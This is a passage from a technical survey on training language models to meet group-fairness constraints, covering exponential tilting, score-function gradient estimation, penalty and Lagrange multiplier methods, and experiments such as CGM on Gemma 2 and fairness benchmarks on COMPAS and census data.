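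*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) returned to the case in which all biographies should be about scientists and half about women. Of the trained model's biographies, 69.0% were about scientists and 27.3% about women. Eikema and colleagues used this model to write drafts, then accepted or rejected each draft at random, favouring texts the model produced too rarely. Accepting one draft in ten gave 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women. Accepting one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%.

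The tilted distribution therefore had nearly the right proportions, and the trained model had not reproduced it. Discarding 999 drafts for every text kept takes too much computation for most uses, but keeping one draft in ten might be acceptable for short texts.

The training objective was partly responsible. Khalifa and colleagues minimised KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to texts that are likely under the target. Reward training in effect minimises KL(model ‖ target), which penalises a model for writing texts that are unlikely under the target, so a model can score well by repeating a few likely ones. Go and colleagues tried both objectives and two other measures of distance on the scientist biographies. All three alternatives did better than the original objective. Minimising KL(model ‖ target) came closest to the required proportions but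 seemed to reduce diversity.

A small model may also be unable to meet some constraints without damage. Khalifa and colleagues collected 4,600 GPT-2 texts containing the word "amazing" and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them in the ordinary way. When the model best predicted the held-out texts, only 56% of its output contained the word. Further training raised that share, but only as the model began to memorise its examples. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these shortfalls are weak evidence about larger models. Smith and colleagues have since applied a related method, which the next section explains, to models with up to nine billion parameters.

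### Against reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning in 17 tests. Each test required every text to have some property, such as containing the word "Paris", mentioning a topic or sounding positive. None set an average for the output as a whole, so the comparison measures how much each method damages the text, not how well it equalises groups.

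Training on the reward alone met the requirement fastest and moved the model furthest from GPT-2. When the task was to sound very positive, the model produced strings such as "high quality performance high quality product". In the same test, a second version that used the tilted weight as the reward wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

Reward training with a KL penalty was a stronger competitor. It met the requirements slightly more often than distributional control, but its results were less stable and less varied. In the positive-sentiment test, two sentences accounted for 7,978 of its 10,000 samples. Distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2 and kept the most variety, but had not reached full compliance when training stopped. Elsahar and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

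A generator could equalise two groups' average quality by giving every user one of a few stock answers that score well, and the quality score might not reflect the loss of variety. The KL term discourages this, but these tests suggest that its effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the model to satisfy the constraint.

### Equal proportions leave quality unchanged

The biography experiment equalised how often men and women appear. It did not concern how well the model writes about them, and the form of the tilt shows that the exact solution would leave any difference in quality untouched. Every biography of a woman has its weight multiplied by the same factor, exp(λ). The factor cancels when one compares two biographies of women, so

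p(text | woman) = p₀(text | woman),

and the same is true for men. If the original's biographies of women scored 6 out of ten on average and those of men scored 7, the closest model with equal proportions would produce the same 6 and 7. To change those averages, the tilt has to include the quality score.

### The regard experiment

Go and colleagues came much closer to a constraint on group quality. They used a score called regard, a trained classifier's rating of how favourably a text portrays a group of people. When they prompted GPT-2 small to write about Christians, the texts scored 0.568 on average, compared with 0.385 for texts about Muslims. They then trained the model so that its texts about Muslims would also average 0.568.

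This experiment has nearly all the parts of a first-moment constraint: a graded score, prompts that name a group, and a target that makes one group's average equal to another's. But the group is that of the people described, not the user's, and the score measures regard, not quality in the sense of the 80/60 example. A flattering but inaccurate paragraph could score well, so the experiment is closer to requiring that text not be derogatory than to requiring equally good answers.

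Training raised the score for Muslims from 67.7% of the score for Christians to an average of 80.1%. If the score for Christians stayed at 0.568, the score for Muslims rose to about 0.455, which closes a little under two fifths of the gap. As with the biographies, training reduced the gap but fell well short of the target.

Go and colleagues measured the target of 0.568 before training and kept it fixed, so only the texts about Muslims have to change. Requiring only that the two averages be equal would instead move both groups in the solution closest to the original model. If regard were a yes-or-no score and the groups had equal weight, the averages would meet at about 0.48, and the model would portray Christians less favourably than before.

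A fixed target can also become outdated during training. The same parameters produce the texts about both groups, so training on prompts about Muslims may change what the model writes about Christians. If the average for Christians rose to 0.60 while the average for Muslims reached 0.568, the model would meet its target but the groups would still be unequal. Any error in the initial measurement has the same effect, so if the true average for Christians was 0.55, a target of 0.568 would be slightly too high.

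A joint constraint compares the groups as they currently are, so it follows such changes. But the developer must keep measuring both groups during training, and must usually adjust the multiplier as the measurements change.

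## Estimating quality gaps and gradients from generated text

The generator has too many possible answers for the developer to compute a group's expected quality exactly, so the developer has to estimate it from a sample. The developer also has to use the same sample to work out which way to change the parameters.

### One training step

Suppose the developer adds a penalty to the usual loss and minimises

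L(θ) + ρd², where d = q(A) − q(B).

Here d is the quality gap and ρ is a weight that the developer fixes in advance. In one training step, the developer draws 64 prompts from each group, has the current generator write an answer to each, and scores all 128 answers. The two groups' average scores estimate q(A) and q(B), and their difference estimates d. Software then computes how each parameter affects the penalised loss and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. The next step uses new answers.

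The sampling error in the gap depends on how the developer picks the prompts. If group A sends 90% of the traffic and the developer samples in proportion, only about 13 of the 128 prompts come from group B. In the 80/60 example, this raises the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its sampling error) from 0.08 to 0.14.

Many prompts with one answer each also give a more precise estimate than a few prompts with many answers each. In the earlier case, half of B's prompts have a 90% chance of success and half have 30%. The standard error of B's average is 0.06 with 64 prompts and one answer to each, but 0.12 with eight prompts and eight answers to each, because the eight prompts may happen to be mostly easy or mostly hard.

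### The gradient of expected quality

A gradient, written ∇, is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. For a single prompt, expected quality is Σ p(y)Q(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y. Only p(y) depends on the parameters, so

∇q = Σ Q(y) ∇p(y).

This sum covers every possible answer, and it isn't yet an average that sampling can estimate. The rule for differentiating a logarithm fixes that. Since ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y), one can replace ∇p(y) with p(y)∇log p(y):

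∇q = Σ p(y) Q(y) ∇log p(y) = E[Q(y) ∇log p(y)].

To estimate the gradient of expected quality for a prompt, the developer samples answers from the generator, multiplies each answer's quality score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the products. For a whole group, the developer also averages over the group's prompts.

Statisticians call ∇log p the score function, which is unrelated to the quality score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this estimator REINFORCE. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the conditions under which the estimator is right on average. The main one is that probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, as they do in a language model.

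Existing training software can compute ∇log p(y). An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and next-token training raises this same sum for its training texts. So the estimator amounts to next-token training on the generator's own answers, with each answer weighted by its quality.

Q need not be differentiable, because the parameters affect how likely an answer is but not how good it is. Q enters the formula only as a number, so it can come from a human rating, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, or a yes-or-no verdict. The main alternative, a pathwise gradient, tracks how each parameter affects the score through the output. The survey notes that this method does not apply when the score is not differentiable. Text is a second obstacle, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount.

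### Subtracting a baseline

The probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so

E[∇log p(y)] = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The developer can therefore subtract any constant b from every quality score without changing the average:

∇q = E[(Q(y) − b) ∇log p(y)].

This constant, called a baseline, affects how noisy the estimate is. If ∇log p(y) is about as large for acceptable answers as for unacceptable ones, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to the average of (Q − b)². For a group with 80% acceptable answers, that average is 0.80 without a baseline and 0.16 with b = 0.8.

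A baseline can also increase the standard error. For a toy generator with only two possible answers, an 80% chance of the acceptable one, and the log-odds as its only parameter, b = 0.8 triples the standard error. The first calculation is the better guide for language models because they have so many possible answers.

A common choice for b is the average score of the other answers in the batch. Leaving out the answer being scored keeps b independent of it, which the argument above requires.

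### What the penalty does to each answer

The gradient of the squared gap is 2d∇d, and ∇d is the difference between the two groups' gradients. Each sampled answer therefore gets a weight that depends on its group and its score. With a gap of 0.2 and each group's average as its baseline, the weights are:

| Answer | Q − b | Weight, in units of ρ/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, group A | 0.2 | −0.08 |
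| Unacceptable, group A | −0.8 | +0.32 |
| Acceptable, group B | 0.4 | +0.16 |
| Unacceptable, group B | −0.6 | −0.24 |

A positive weight makes an answer more likely, and the largest weight in the table is on unacceptable answers to group A. The penalty therefore trains the generator to give group A more of these answers, and only the usual loss L(θ) counteracts this.

### When the text determines the group

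So far the prompt has determined the group. If the generator chooses whom to write about, as in the biography experiment, the group becomes a property of the output. Let G(y) be 1 if text y is about group a and 0 otherwise. The group's average quality is now a ratio,

q(a) = E[G(y)Q(y)] / E[G(y)],

and training can change the bottom as well as the top. The rule for differentiating a ratio gives

∇q(a) = (∇E[G(y)Q(y)] − q(a) ∇E[G(y)]) / E[G(y)].

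The term with q(a) in front is new. Suppose a tenth of all biographies are about women and these score 6 out of 10 on average, so the numerator of the ratio is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If the generator writes twice as many biographies of women at the same average quality, the numerator doubles to 1.2. A developer who left out the new term would reward the generator for writing more biographies of women, not better ones.

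Applying the score-function formula to both parts gives

∇q(a) = E[G(y)(Q(y) − q(a)) ∇log p(y)] / E[G(y)].

This formula resembles the earlier one with q(a) as the baseline, but here the developer can't choose a different baseline. Changing b would add a multiple of the gradient of the group's share of texts, which is generally not zero.

The ratio is also harder to estimate. When 7.4% of biographies are about women, as with the GPT-2 model that Khalifa and colleagues started from, a batch of 64 contains about five biographies of women on average. About one batch in 140 contains none, so the group's quality can't be measured from that batch. Naming the group in the prompt, as Go and colleagues did in the regard experiment, avoids this problem.

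### Noise in the gap, and bias in its square

A yes-or-no score with average q has variance q(1 − q). With 64 answers per group, the standard error of the gap in the 80/60 example is

√(0.8 × 0.2/64 + 0.6 × 0.4/64) = √0.00625 ≈ 0.08.

In about 95% of batches, the estimated gap falls between roughly 0.04 and 0.36. The estimate nearly always has the right sign at first, but the sign becomes less reliable as training shrinks the true gap. Once the true gap is down to 0.05, about one batch in four shows group B ahead, and the penalty in that step pushes the model in the wrong direction. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,000 answers per group.

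Training can tolerate a good deal of this noise because it consists of many small steps, and errors that are zero on average tend to cancel. Squaring the gap produces an error that does not cancel. The average of a squared estimate is the true square plus the variance of the estimate:

E[(estimated gap)²] = 0.2² + 0.00625 = 0.04625.

The naive squared gap is therefore too large by about 0.006 on average, or 16%. If both groups were at 70%, the true squared gap would be zero, but the estimate would average 0.0066, the square of a gap of about 0.08.

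The remedy is to estimate the variance from the same answers and subtract it. With q̂ for a group's average in the batch, the corrected estimate is

(q̂_A − q̂_B)² − q̂_A(1 − q̂_A)/63 − q̂_B(1 − q̂_B)/63.

The divisor is 63 rather than 64 because answers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. For graded scores, the developer subtracts each group's sample variance divided by 64. The corrected estimate of the squared gap is negative in some batches, such as those where the two groups' averages match. When the true squared gap is zero, an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero to offset the times it lands above.

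The gradient 2d∇d has the same problem if the developer estimates both d and ∇d from the same answers. If the developer uses each group's average score as the baseline, the error works like an extra penalty on the variance of that group's scores. For a yes-or-no score, this pushes the group's success rate further from 50%, regardless of the gap. The effect is tiny with 64 answers but nearly thirteen times as large with five.

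### A precursor in machine translation

Hoang, Calapodescu and Dymetman (2018), in *Moment Matching Training for Neural Machine Translation*, met this problem when they could sample only five translations per sentence. They kept the ordinary next-token loss and added a penalty on the squared difference between a feature's average over the model's translations and its value in the human reference translation. This objective has the same form as L(θ) + ρd², except that the target is a fixed number for each sentence.

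They show that the bias is most extreme with a single sample. The same translation then supplies both factors in the gradient, so their product is a square and cannot be negative. Training would therefore discourage whatever translation the model had just produced, good or bad. To fix this, they estimate the model's average for each translation from the other four, and they prove that this makes the gradient correct on average.

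One experiment used the ratio of a translation's length to that of its source, and the other used word pairs from an automatically built bilingual dictionary. On a small English–Vietnamese dataset of about 133,000 sentences, the length feature raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, slightly from 28.53 to 29.17, and the dictionary feature raised it to 29.11. The penalty reduced the differences it targeted by about 27% for length and 3% for the dictionary, so most of the mismatch remained.

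Hoang and colleagues also stress that moments cannot replace the ordinary loss. Matching lengths alone would produce translations of the right length with any content.

### Two losses for a target average

Smith and colleagues turned these estimates into a general fine-tuning method called "calibrating generative models" (CGM). The developer chooses one or more statistics h(y) of the output and a fixed target h* for the average of each. CGM then uses one of two losses to look for the model that meets these targets while staying closest to the original.

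The first, CGM-relax, is a penalty:

‖E[h(y)] − h*‖² + β KL(new generator ‖ original generator).

The first term is the sum of the squared constraint violations. The weight β has the same role as in reward training. If the generator could be any distribution, the minimum would be an exponential tilt of the original that falls slightly short of the target, by an amount roughly proportional to β when β is small. For example, if a group's success rate starts at 60% and the target is 70%, it would reach 68.2% with β = 0.1 and 69.8% with β = 0.01.

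Each step of CGM-relax samples a batch from the current model and computes the statistics and the squared miss with its bias correction. It estimates the KL term from the same batch, using the average of the other samples as a baseline for each sample. Standard differentiation software does not account for how the choice of samples depends on the parameters, so the algorithm multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a frozen copy of that model. The ratio is always 1, so it doesn't change the value of the loss, but the ratio's gradient is ∇log p(y), the factor that the score-function formula needs.

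The second loss, CGM-reward, trains the model to match the tilted distribution. The algorithm first fits the tilt's multipliers to a large sample from the original model, as Khalifa and colleagues do. It then uses the multipliers times the statistics as the reward in standard reward training with a KL penalty, which minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from Khalifa and colleagues' method.

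The fitting stage can fail. With a single yes-or-no property, no multiplier exists if none of the sampled texts has the property. With many properties, the sample has to contain texts that combine them. If a developer wants each of 30 properties to appear in 80% of outputs, the average output must have 24 of them, and no reweighting can achieve that unless at least one sampled text has 24 or more.

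### Where each version breaks down

Smith and colleagues tested the limits of CGM-relax and CGM-reward in simulations with simple numerical distributions, where they could compute the ideal answer. In one test, they trained a model to produce a rare kind of output 80% of the time, using 100 samples per step. Both methods succeeded when the original model produced that output only once in a thousand samples, even though about nine in ten batches from that model would contain no example. For rarer outputs, CGM-reward left the model unchanged. CGM-relax came close to the ideal in some runs and left the model unchanged in others, depending on whether enough examples appeared in the samples.

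The two versions differed more as the number of constraints grew. CGM-reward worked well with fewer than ten constraints, but beyond about 30 its fitting stage usually had no solution. CGM-relax still removed most of the error with 1,000 constraints, using 10,000 samples per step, though it moved further from the original model than the ideal solution would have. It also did better than CGM-reward when the researchers supplied the exact multipliers, so the fitting stage was not CGM-reward's only weakness.

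A developer with 48 combined groups would exceed the limit of 30, but the limit may not apply when each group has its own prompts, because the developer can then fit one multiplier per group from that group's answers. The limit matters when many constraints concern the same outputs. For example, Smith and colleagues had to cut 99 constraints to 15 before they could run CGM-reward on a protein generator.

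Meeting the targets can also damage the output. After CGM-relax trained an image generator to produce six wild animals in equal proportions, the imbalance fell by about two thirds, but about 8% of the images showed none of the six.

### Stories about doctors and pilots

The language experiments looked at the gender of characters in children's stories. The first version of the paper used TinyStories-33M, a very small model. Only 16% of the model's stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance over five times more than the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but moved the model further from the original.

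Smith and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and used a much larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. They asked it for simple stories about characters in eight professions, including doctor, pilot and nurse. Their prompt already included an instruction to make characters male or female with roughly equal probability, which reduced the gender imbalance but did not remove it.

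The statistic h was 1 for a female character, −1 for a male character and 0 if the gender was unclear. The target was an average of 0 for every profession. A short program assigned the values from the pronoun that opened the second sentence or, if there was none, from titles and first names in the first sentence. Each step used 64 stories per profession, and training took 200 steps, or six hours on one processor.

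CGM-relax reduced the imbalance by up to 94%. The method of Khalifa and colleagues reduced it by about 81%, and CGM-reward by slightly more. These figures are averages over the trained professions. In the first version's experiment, CGM reduced the imbalance for only some of six other professions.

This result partly addresses the concern about noise. With 64 stories per step, the standard error of h for a balanced profession is about 0.125. The imbalance measure runs from 0 to 1, so a 94% reduction leaves at most 0.06, about half that error. Training could reduce the imbalance below the error of a single step's estimate because its steps together used 12,800 stories per profession.

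However, an average of 0 would also result if every character's gender were unclear. The imbalance measure would not reveal such a shift because it compares only the male and female characters. The CGM-relax loss cannot rule out this shift because it compares only averages, as Diamant and Trippe (2026) show in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*.

Like the biography experiment, both story experiments constrained how often men and women appear, not the quality of the texts about them. The estimator would work the same way if a quality score replaced h and the other group's current average replaced the fixed target, but scoring would take far more work. Training Gemma involved scoring 102,400 stories, which is easy for a program that looks up pronouns but impractical for human judges. A developer would almost certainly need an automatic score, such as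 one from a reward model, and the groups would then be equal only as measured by that score.

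## Enforcing the constraint with penalties and multipliers

A developer who can estimate the quality gap and its gradient must still weigh the gap against the usual loss. The developer can fix that weight in advance, as a penalty, or adjust it during training until the gap closes, as a multiplier.

The 80/60 example is simple enough to work through both. As before, each group sends half the prompts, and the loss is the distance from the original generator:

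L = ½ KL_A + ½ KL_B.

Here KL_A and KL_B are the divergences on each group's prompts, and d is again the quality gap, which starts at 0.2.

### What a fixed penalty leaves behind

With a fixed penalty, training minimises L + ρd². The penalty pushes the groups together with a force of 2ρd, which weakens as the gap d closes, while the loss L pulls the generator back towards the original with increasing force. The two forces balance before the gap reaches zero. In the example, the remaining gap is 7.6 points with ρ = 1, 1.2 points with ρ = 10 and 0.1 points with ρ = 100.

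Raising ρ also magnifies noise. With 64 answers per group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.08. At ρ = 100, an error of that size changes the force by 16, while a force of about 0.245 is enough to hold the groups equal. Training would need very small steps to stay stable.

A penalty on the absolute gap, ρ|d|, instead exerts a force of ρ however small the gap is, so in theory any ρ above 0.245 closes the gap completely. But the developer doesn't know that threshold in advance, and the force reverses at full strength whenever the estimated gap changes sign, which happens often once the true gap is small.

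In both versions the developer chooses a weight and then finds out what gap it produces. A multiplier method lets the user set the largest acceptable disparity directly, which is partly why Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) use multipliers for classifiers in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*.

### A multiplier that follows the gap

A multiplier μ replaces the penalty with a term proportional to the signed gap, so training minimises L + μd. After each round, the developer updates the multiplier:

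μ ← μ + ηd,

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while group A is ahead, falls if group B gets ahead, and stops changing only when the gap is zero.

For any fixed μ, the best generator is the exponential tilt derived earlier. It lowers A's log-odds by 2μ and raises B's by 2μ, with the factor of 2 arising because each group carries half the loss. Starting from μ = 0 with η = 1, and finding the best generator again after each update, gives:

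| Updates | Multiplier | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 72.8% | 69.1% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 71.3% | 70.7% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 71.1% | 71.0% | 0.1 |

The multiplier approaches 0.245, half the tilt of 0.49 found earlier, and both groups approach 71%.

With η = 1, the multiplier is the sum of all the gaps so far, so it can still affect training when the current gap is zero, which a squared penalty cannot do. Summing the gaps also smooths out noise. With η = 0.01, an error of 0.08 in one batch changes the multiplier by only 0.0008.

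To allow A a lead of up to five points, the update adds η(d − 0.05) to the multiplier and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. In the example, A ends at 73.5% and B at 68.5%, with a multiplier of about 0.18. A second multiplier limits B's lead to five points, and here it stays at zero.

### The price of equality

The final multiplier is the rate at which the loss would fall if the developer allowed group A a slightly larger lead. With a multiplier of 0.245, letting A lead by one point would lower the loss by about 0.0024, a tenth of the 0.025 that full equality adds. Each further point of narrowing raises the loss by more than the one before. Narrowing the lead from 20 points to 19 adds less than 0.0001, and closing the first ten points adds about a quarter of the total increase.

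The multiplier on an equality constraint can be negative. If the developer had written the gap as q(B) − q(A), the same solution would have a multiplier of −0.245. The multiplier on a one-sided limit is never negative, because loosening the limit can't make the best achievable loss worse. Changing the target of an equality can move the loss in either direction. Here, requiring a one-point lead for A would lower the loss, and requiring a one-point lead for B would raise it. Software that keeps every multiplier positive would therefore enforce an equality in only one direction.

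Multipliers can also show which requirements are hard to meet. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) trained an image classifier to fit the training images in each of 100 categories perfectly, with one multiplier per category. Training error then no longer differed between categories, but the final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the error on new images. Barthakur and Chamon don't claim to have fully explained this. If it also held for groups of users, a large multiplier would be an early warning of higher error on new data for that group.

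### Why equality needs stronger conditions than a limit

Most theory about training with constraints covers inequalities and usually assumes Slater's condition, which requires some model to meet every limit with room to spare. If the gap between groups must stay below five points, a model with a gap of three qualifies, and small errors don't push it over the limit. No model can satisfy an equality constraint with room to spare, because any deviation violates it.

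Barthakur and Chamon replace Slater's condition with a stronger one. For every combination of sufficiently small violations, in any direction, some available model must have exactly those violations, both in the whole population and in the training sample. The constraints can then still be met if their targets shift slightly.

This condition fails when group equality is written, as it often is, with one equation per group comparing that group with the overall average. If two equally large groups, A and B, make up all users and A is 0.1 above the average, B has to be 0.1 below it, so no model can violate just one equation. Barthakur and Chamon's fairness example has this problem when its groups cover everyone without overlap. Dropping one group's equation fixes the problem without weakening the requirement, because the remaining equations imply the missing one.

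Replacing the equality d = 0 with the inequality d² ≤ 0 doesn't change which models satisfy the constraint, but no finite multiplier can then balance the slope of the loss, because the slope of d² is zero where d is zero. Barthakur and Chamon prove for a simple system of linear equations that the multiplier grows without limit as the permitted squared violation shrinks to zero. For the same reason, a squared penalty with a fixed weight doesn't bring d all the way to zero.

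### The error bound

Their main theorem concerns the lowest loss that a model from the chosen family can reach while satisfying the constraints exactly in the population. It bounds the difference between that loss and the value that the multiplier method computes from a sample. In slightly simplified notation, the difference is, with high probability, at most

(1 + m₁)Kν + K K_θ R(ν) + (1 + m₂)ζ(N).

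The first term measures how well the model family can approximate the ideal solution, which is the best one in a much larger class of functions. The nearest model in the family is within ν of this solution. K limits how fast the loss and the constraints can change with the model's output, and m₁ is the total size of the ideal problem's multipliers. A constraint with a large multiplier therefore increases the effect of any approximation error.

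The second term distinguishes equality constraints from inequality constraints. R(ν) describes how far the parameters may have to move to satisfy the constraints exactly, starting from the worst model that violates them by no more than Kν. K_θ limits how fast the output can change with the parameters. With an inequality, a proof can usually avoid this term by tightening the limit slightly, so that an approximation of the ideal solution still satisfies the original limit, but an equality cannot be tightened.

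The third term is sampling error. For every model in the family, ζ(N) bounds the difference between the sample average and the true average. N is the size of the smallest sample involved, which in a fairness problem is often the sample from the smallest group. The factor m₂ again reflects the size of the multipliers.

A richer model family lowers ν but usually raises ζ(N), as in ordinary machine learning. The theorem bounds an error in the loss, so it doesn't give the size of the final model's gap.

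### The algorithm and the COMPAS experiment

Barthakur and Chamon's algorithm alternates between the two steps in the table above. First, it minimises the loss plus the multiplier terms, at least approximately. Then it adds η times each violation to the corresponding multiplier, resetting negative multipliers to zero for inequality constraints but not for equality constraints. In the experiments, a single gradient step replaces the full minimisation.

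The fairness experiment used COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, used 23 features to predict whether each of 6,172 people would reoffend within two years. The constraint required the same rate of positive predictions in every racial group. This rate jumps whenever a prediction flips, so Barthakur and Chamon replaced it with a smooth approximation. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

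Exact equality gave the smallest differences between groups. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave similar differences and indistinguishable multipliers, while a tolerance of 0.01 visibly changed both. Barthakur and Chamon see this as a reason to require equality rather than choose a tolerance. But a developer who sets a tolerance of 0.01 has accepted a gap of about that size, so the extra disparity isn't a failure of the method. The experiment is better evidence that exact equality is as easy to train for as a very tight tolerance, at least with a small classifier and the whole training set available at every step.

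Another experiment used fixed targets, requiring every group to have the same chosen rate of positive predictions. A target of 50%, close to the 46% of people who actually reoffended, matched the accuracy of the equality constraint and converged in about 400 passes through the data. A target of 90% had not met the stopping criterion after ten times as many passes, and the resulting classifier gave nearly everyone the same prediction. A badly chosen target can therefore make a model useless even when the model treats the groups equally.

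### From classifiers to generators

This theory only partly applies to language models. Expected quality is linear in the probabilities of the possible answers, and KL divergence is convex in them. So if the generator can represent any distribution over answers, the constrained problem and its multiplier version have the same solution, and the procedure in the table above converges to it.

Barthakur and Chamon need a more complex argument because they allow non-convex losses. Their proof assumes that no single input has positive probability. This is reasonable for continuous measurements but false for text, since many users send the same short prompt. The assumption is unnecessary for a generator because it already chooses randomly among different answers to the same prompt.

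However, the constraint is not linear in the network's weights. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, gives a similar theorem for this setting. The error from using multipliers depends mainly on how far the network is from being able to represent any distribution, and it disappears if that distance is zero. The distance corresponds to ν above and is probably small for a large network, but it is hard to measure.

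The sampling term in Barthakur and Chamon's bound is also incomplete for a generator, because it covers the choice of prompts but not the extra noise from sampling answers.

### Overshooting

A multiplier can overshoot if η is too large. If the developer finds the best generator after every update in the 80/60 example, the process converges for η up to about 2.4. With η = 3 it never converges, and the groups end up swapping places at every update, with one at 20% and the other at 96%.

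The multiplier still averages 0.245 in this cycle. If a developer tossed a coin for each prompt to choose between the two generators, both groups would get acceptable answers 58% of the time. This mixture satisfies the constraint, but 58% is well below the 71% that both groups could have had, and each generator alone is extremely unfair.

Guarantees for multiplier methods often concern averages over training rounds. Barthakur and Chamon's guarantee, for example, covers the average over all rounds of the loss plus the multiplier terms, not the last model. But developers normally release the last model or one chosen checkpoint, because keeping many copies of a large model and picking one at random is impractical.

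Overshooting gets worse when the model learns slowly. Suppose that at each step the log-odds move only 5% of the way towards their best values for the current multiplier, and the multiplier then grows by the full gap. By step 8 the multiplier has reached 1.04, more than four times its final value, because the gap closes slowly. By step 16 group B is almost 14 points ahead. The swings then gradually shrink. Cutting η to 0.01 prevents the overshoot, but the gap then takes about 320 steps to fall to one point.

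*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses where these swings come from. Its simplest example has a model variable x and a multiplier y, with the product xy as the only objective. Each step moves x in the direction that raises the product and y in the direction that lowers it. If both variables take steps of size α at the same time, they spiral away from the solution, and their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

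A KL term pulls the spiral inwards, but whether the updates converge depends on the step sizes. In a toy example from Li and colleagues, where the generator has two possible answers, ordinary updates fail to converge with a KL weight of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that they would have converged with step sizes below about 0.24.

Their remedy is an "optimistic" update, which uses a prediction of the next gradient. In the version they used for a language model, the multiplier is updated using 2g_t − g_(t−1), where g_t is the current gradient with respect to the multiplier and g_(t−1) is the previous one. If the gap has just fallen from 18 points to 15, the multiplier is updated as if the gap were 12. This makes the last model converge in the toy example. Li and colleagues prove that the last model also converges when the generator can represent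 any distribution. For a real network, they prove only that the last model ends up in a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on estimation errors.

Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to be helpful while keeping its safety score above a minimum. The optimistic version met the safety requirement and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than the version trained with ordinary updates. They chose large step sizes, including 0.5 for the multiplier, to make the ordinary method unstable. The comparison therefore shows that optimism makes training more robust, but ordinary updates might still work with carefully chosen step sizes.

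Two details would need to change to enforce equal quality. The proofs assume Slater's condition, which no equality constraint meets. The experiment updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive, so an equality constraint would need a second multiplier for the opposite direction.

### A benchmark on census data

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of enforcing a group constraint on small batches of data. It states that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge in this general setting, where the loss and constraints are both noisy and neither is convex or smooth.

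In the first task, a small neural network used 17,917 census records to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. Two of the methods use an augmented Lagrangian (ALM), which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. The smoothed version, SSL-ALM, also discourages sudden changes in the parameters. It estimates the violation and its gradient from separate samples, which avoids the bias in the squared gap described earlier.

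Switching Subgradient uses no multiplier. Each step reduces the loss if the constraint holds within a tolerance, and reduces the constraint violation otherwise. Stochastic Ghost computes each step by solving a small constrained problem built from random batches. The two baselines were ordinary training and training with a fixed penalty on the groups' difference in accuracy.

The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. Besides the error rate, it shows how much the groups differ in their rate of positive predictions, both overall and among people with the same true income category.

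| Method | Error rate | Difference overall | Difference at same true income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| ALM | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. SSL-ALM reduced the value in the table's last column by about 30% but added 1.4 points of error. ALM did well on the two measures in the table but badly on a third, which compares how often a given prediction is correct in each group. Its disparity on that measure was 0.221 on test data, compared with 0.061 for ordinary training.

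Switching Subgradient satisfied the loss constraint best, but its predictions were no fairer than those of ordinary training on either measure. Kliachkin and colleagues suggest that it favoured minimising the loss over satisfying the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with how well it satisfied the constraint. A simpler explanation is that the constraint equalises only average loss, and two groups with the same average loss can still receive positive predictions at very different rates.

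The second task used five groups based on marital status in Virginia. Ordinary training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A penalty on absolute differences, with a weight of 0.4, satisfied all five constraints on the training data but eventually violated the constraint for divorced people on the test data. Three constrained methods, including SSL-ALM, stayed within the limits. Overall performance was otherwise similar. The methods differed more clearly in tuning, as results with the penalty depended heavily on its weight, while the constrained methods, especially SSL-ALM, were less sensitive to their settings.

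### Constrained fine-tuning of a language model

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on a collection of conversations. Training minimised the next-token loss on those conversations while requiring the average reward of the model's own answers to reach set minimums. This has the same structure as the first-moment constraint, but with minimums instead of equality between groups.

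They used a logarithmic barrier instead of learning multipliers. If an average reward is a distance s above its minimum, the barrier adds −m log s to the loss, where m is a small positive number. This acts like a multiplier of m/s, which is small when the average is well above the minimum and large when it is close. They gradually lowered m during training, so the barrier had a strong effect only increasingly close to the minimum. For averages below the minimum, a straight line continues the curve, so training can start from a model that breaks the constraint.

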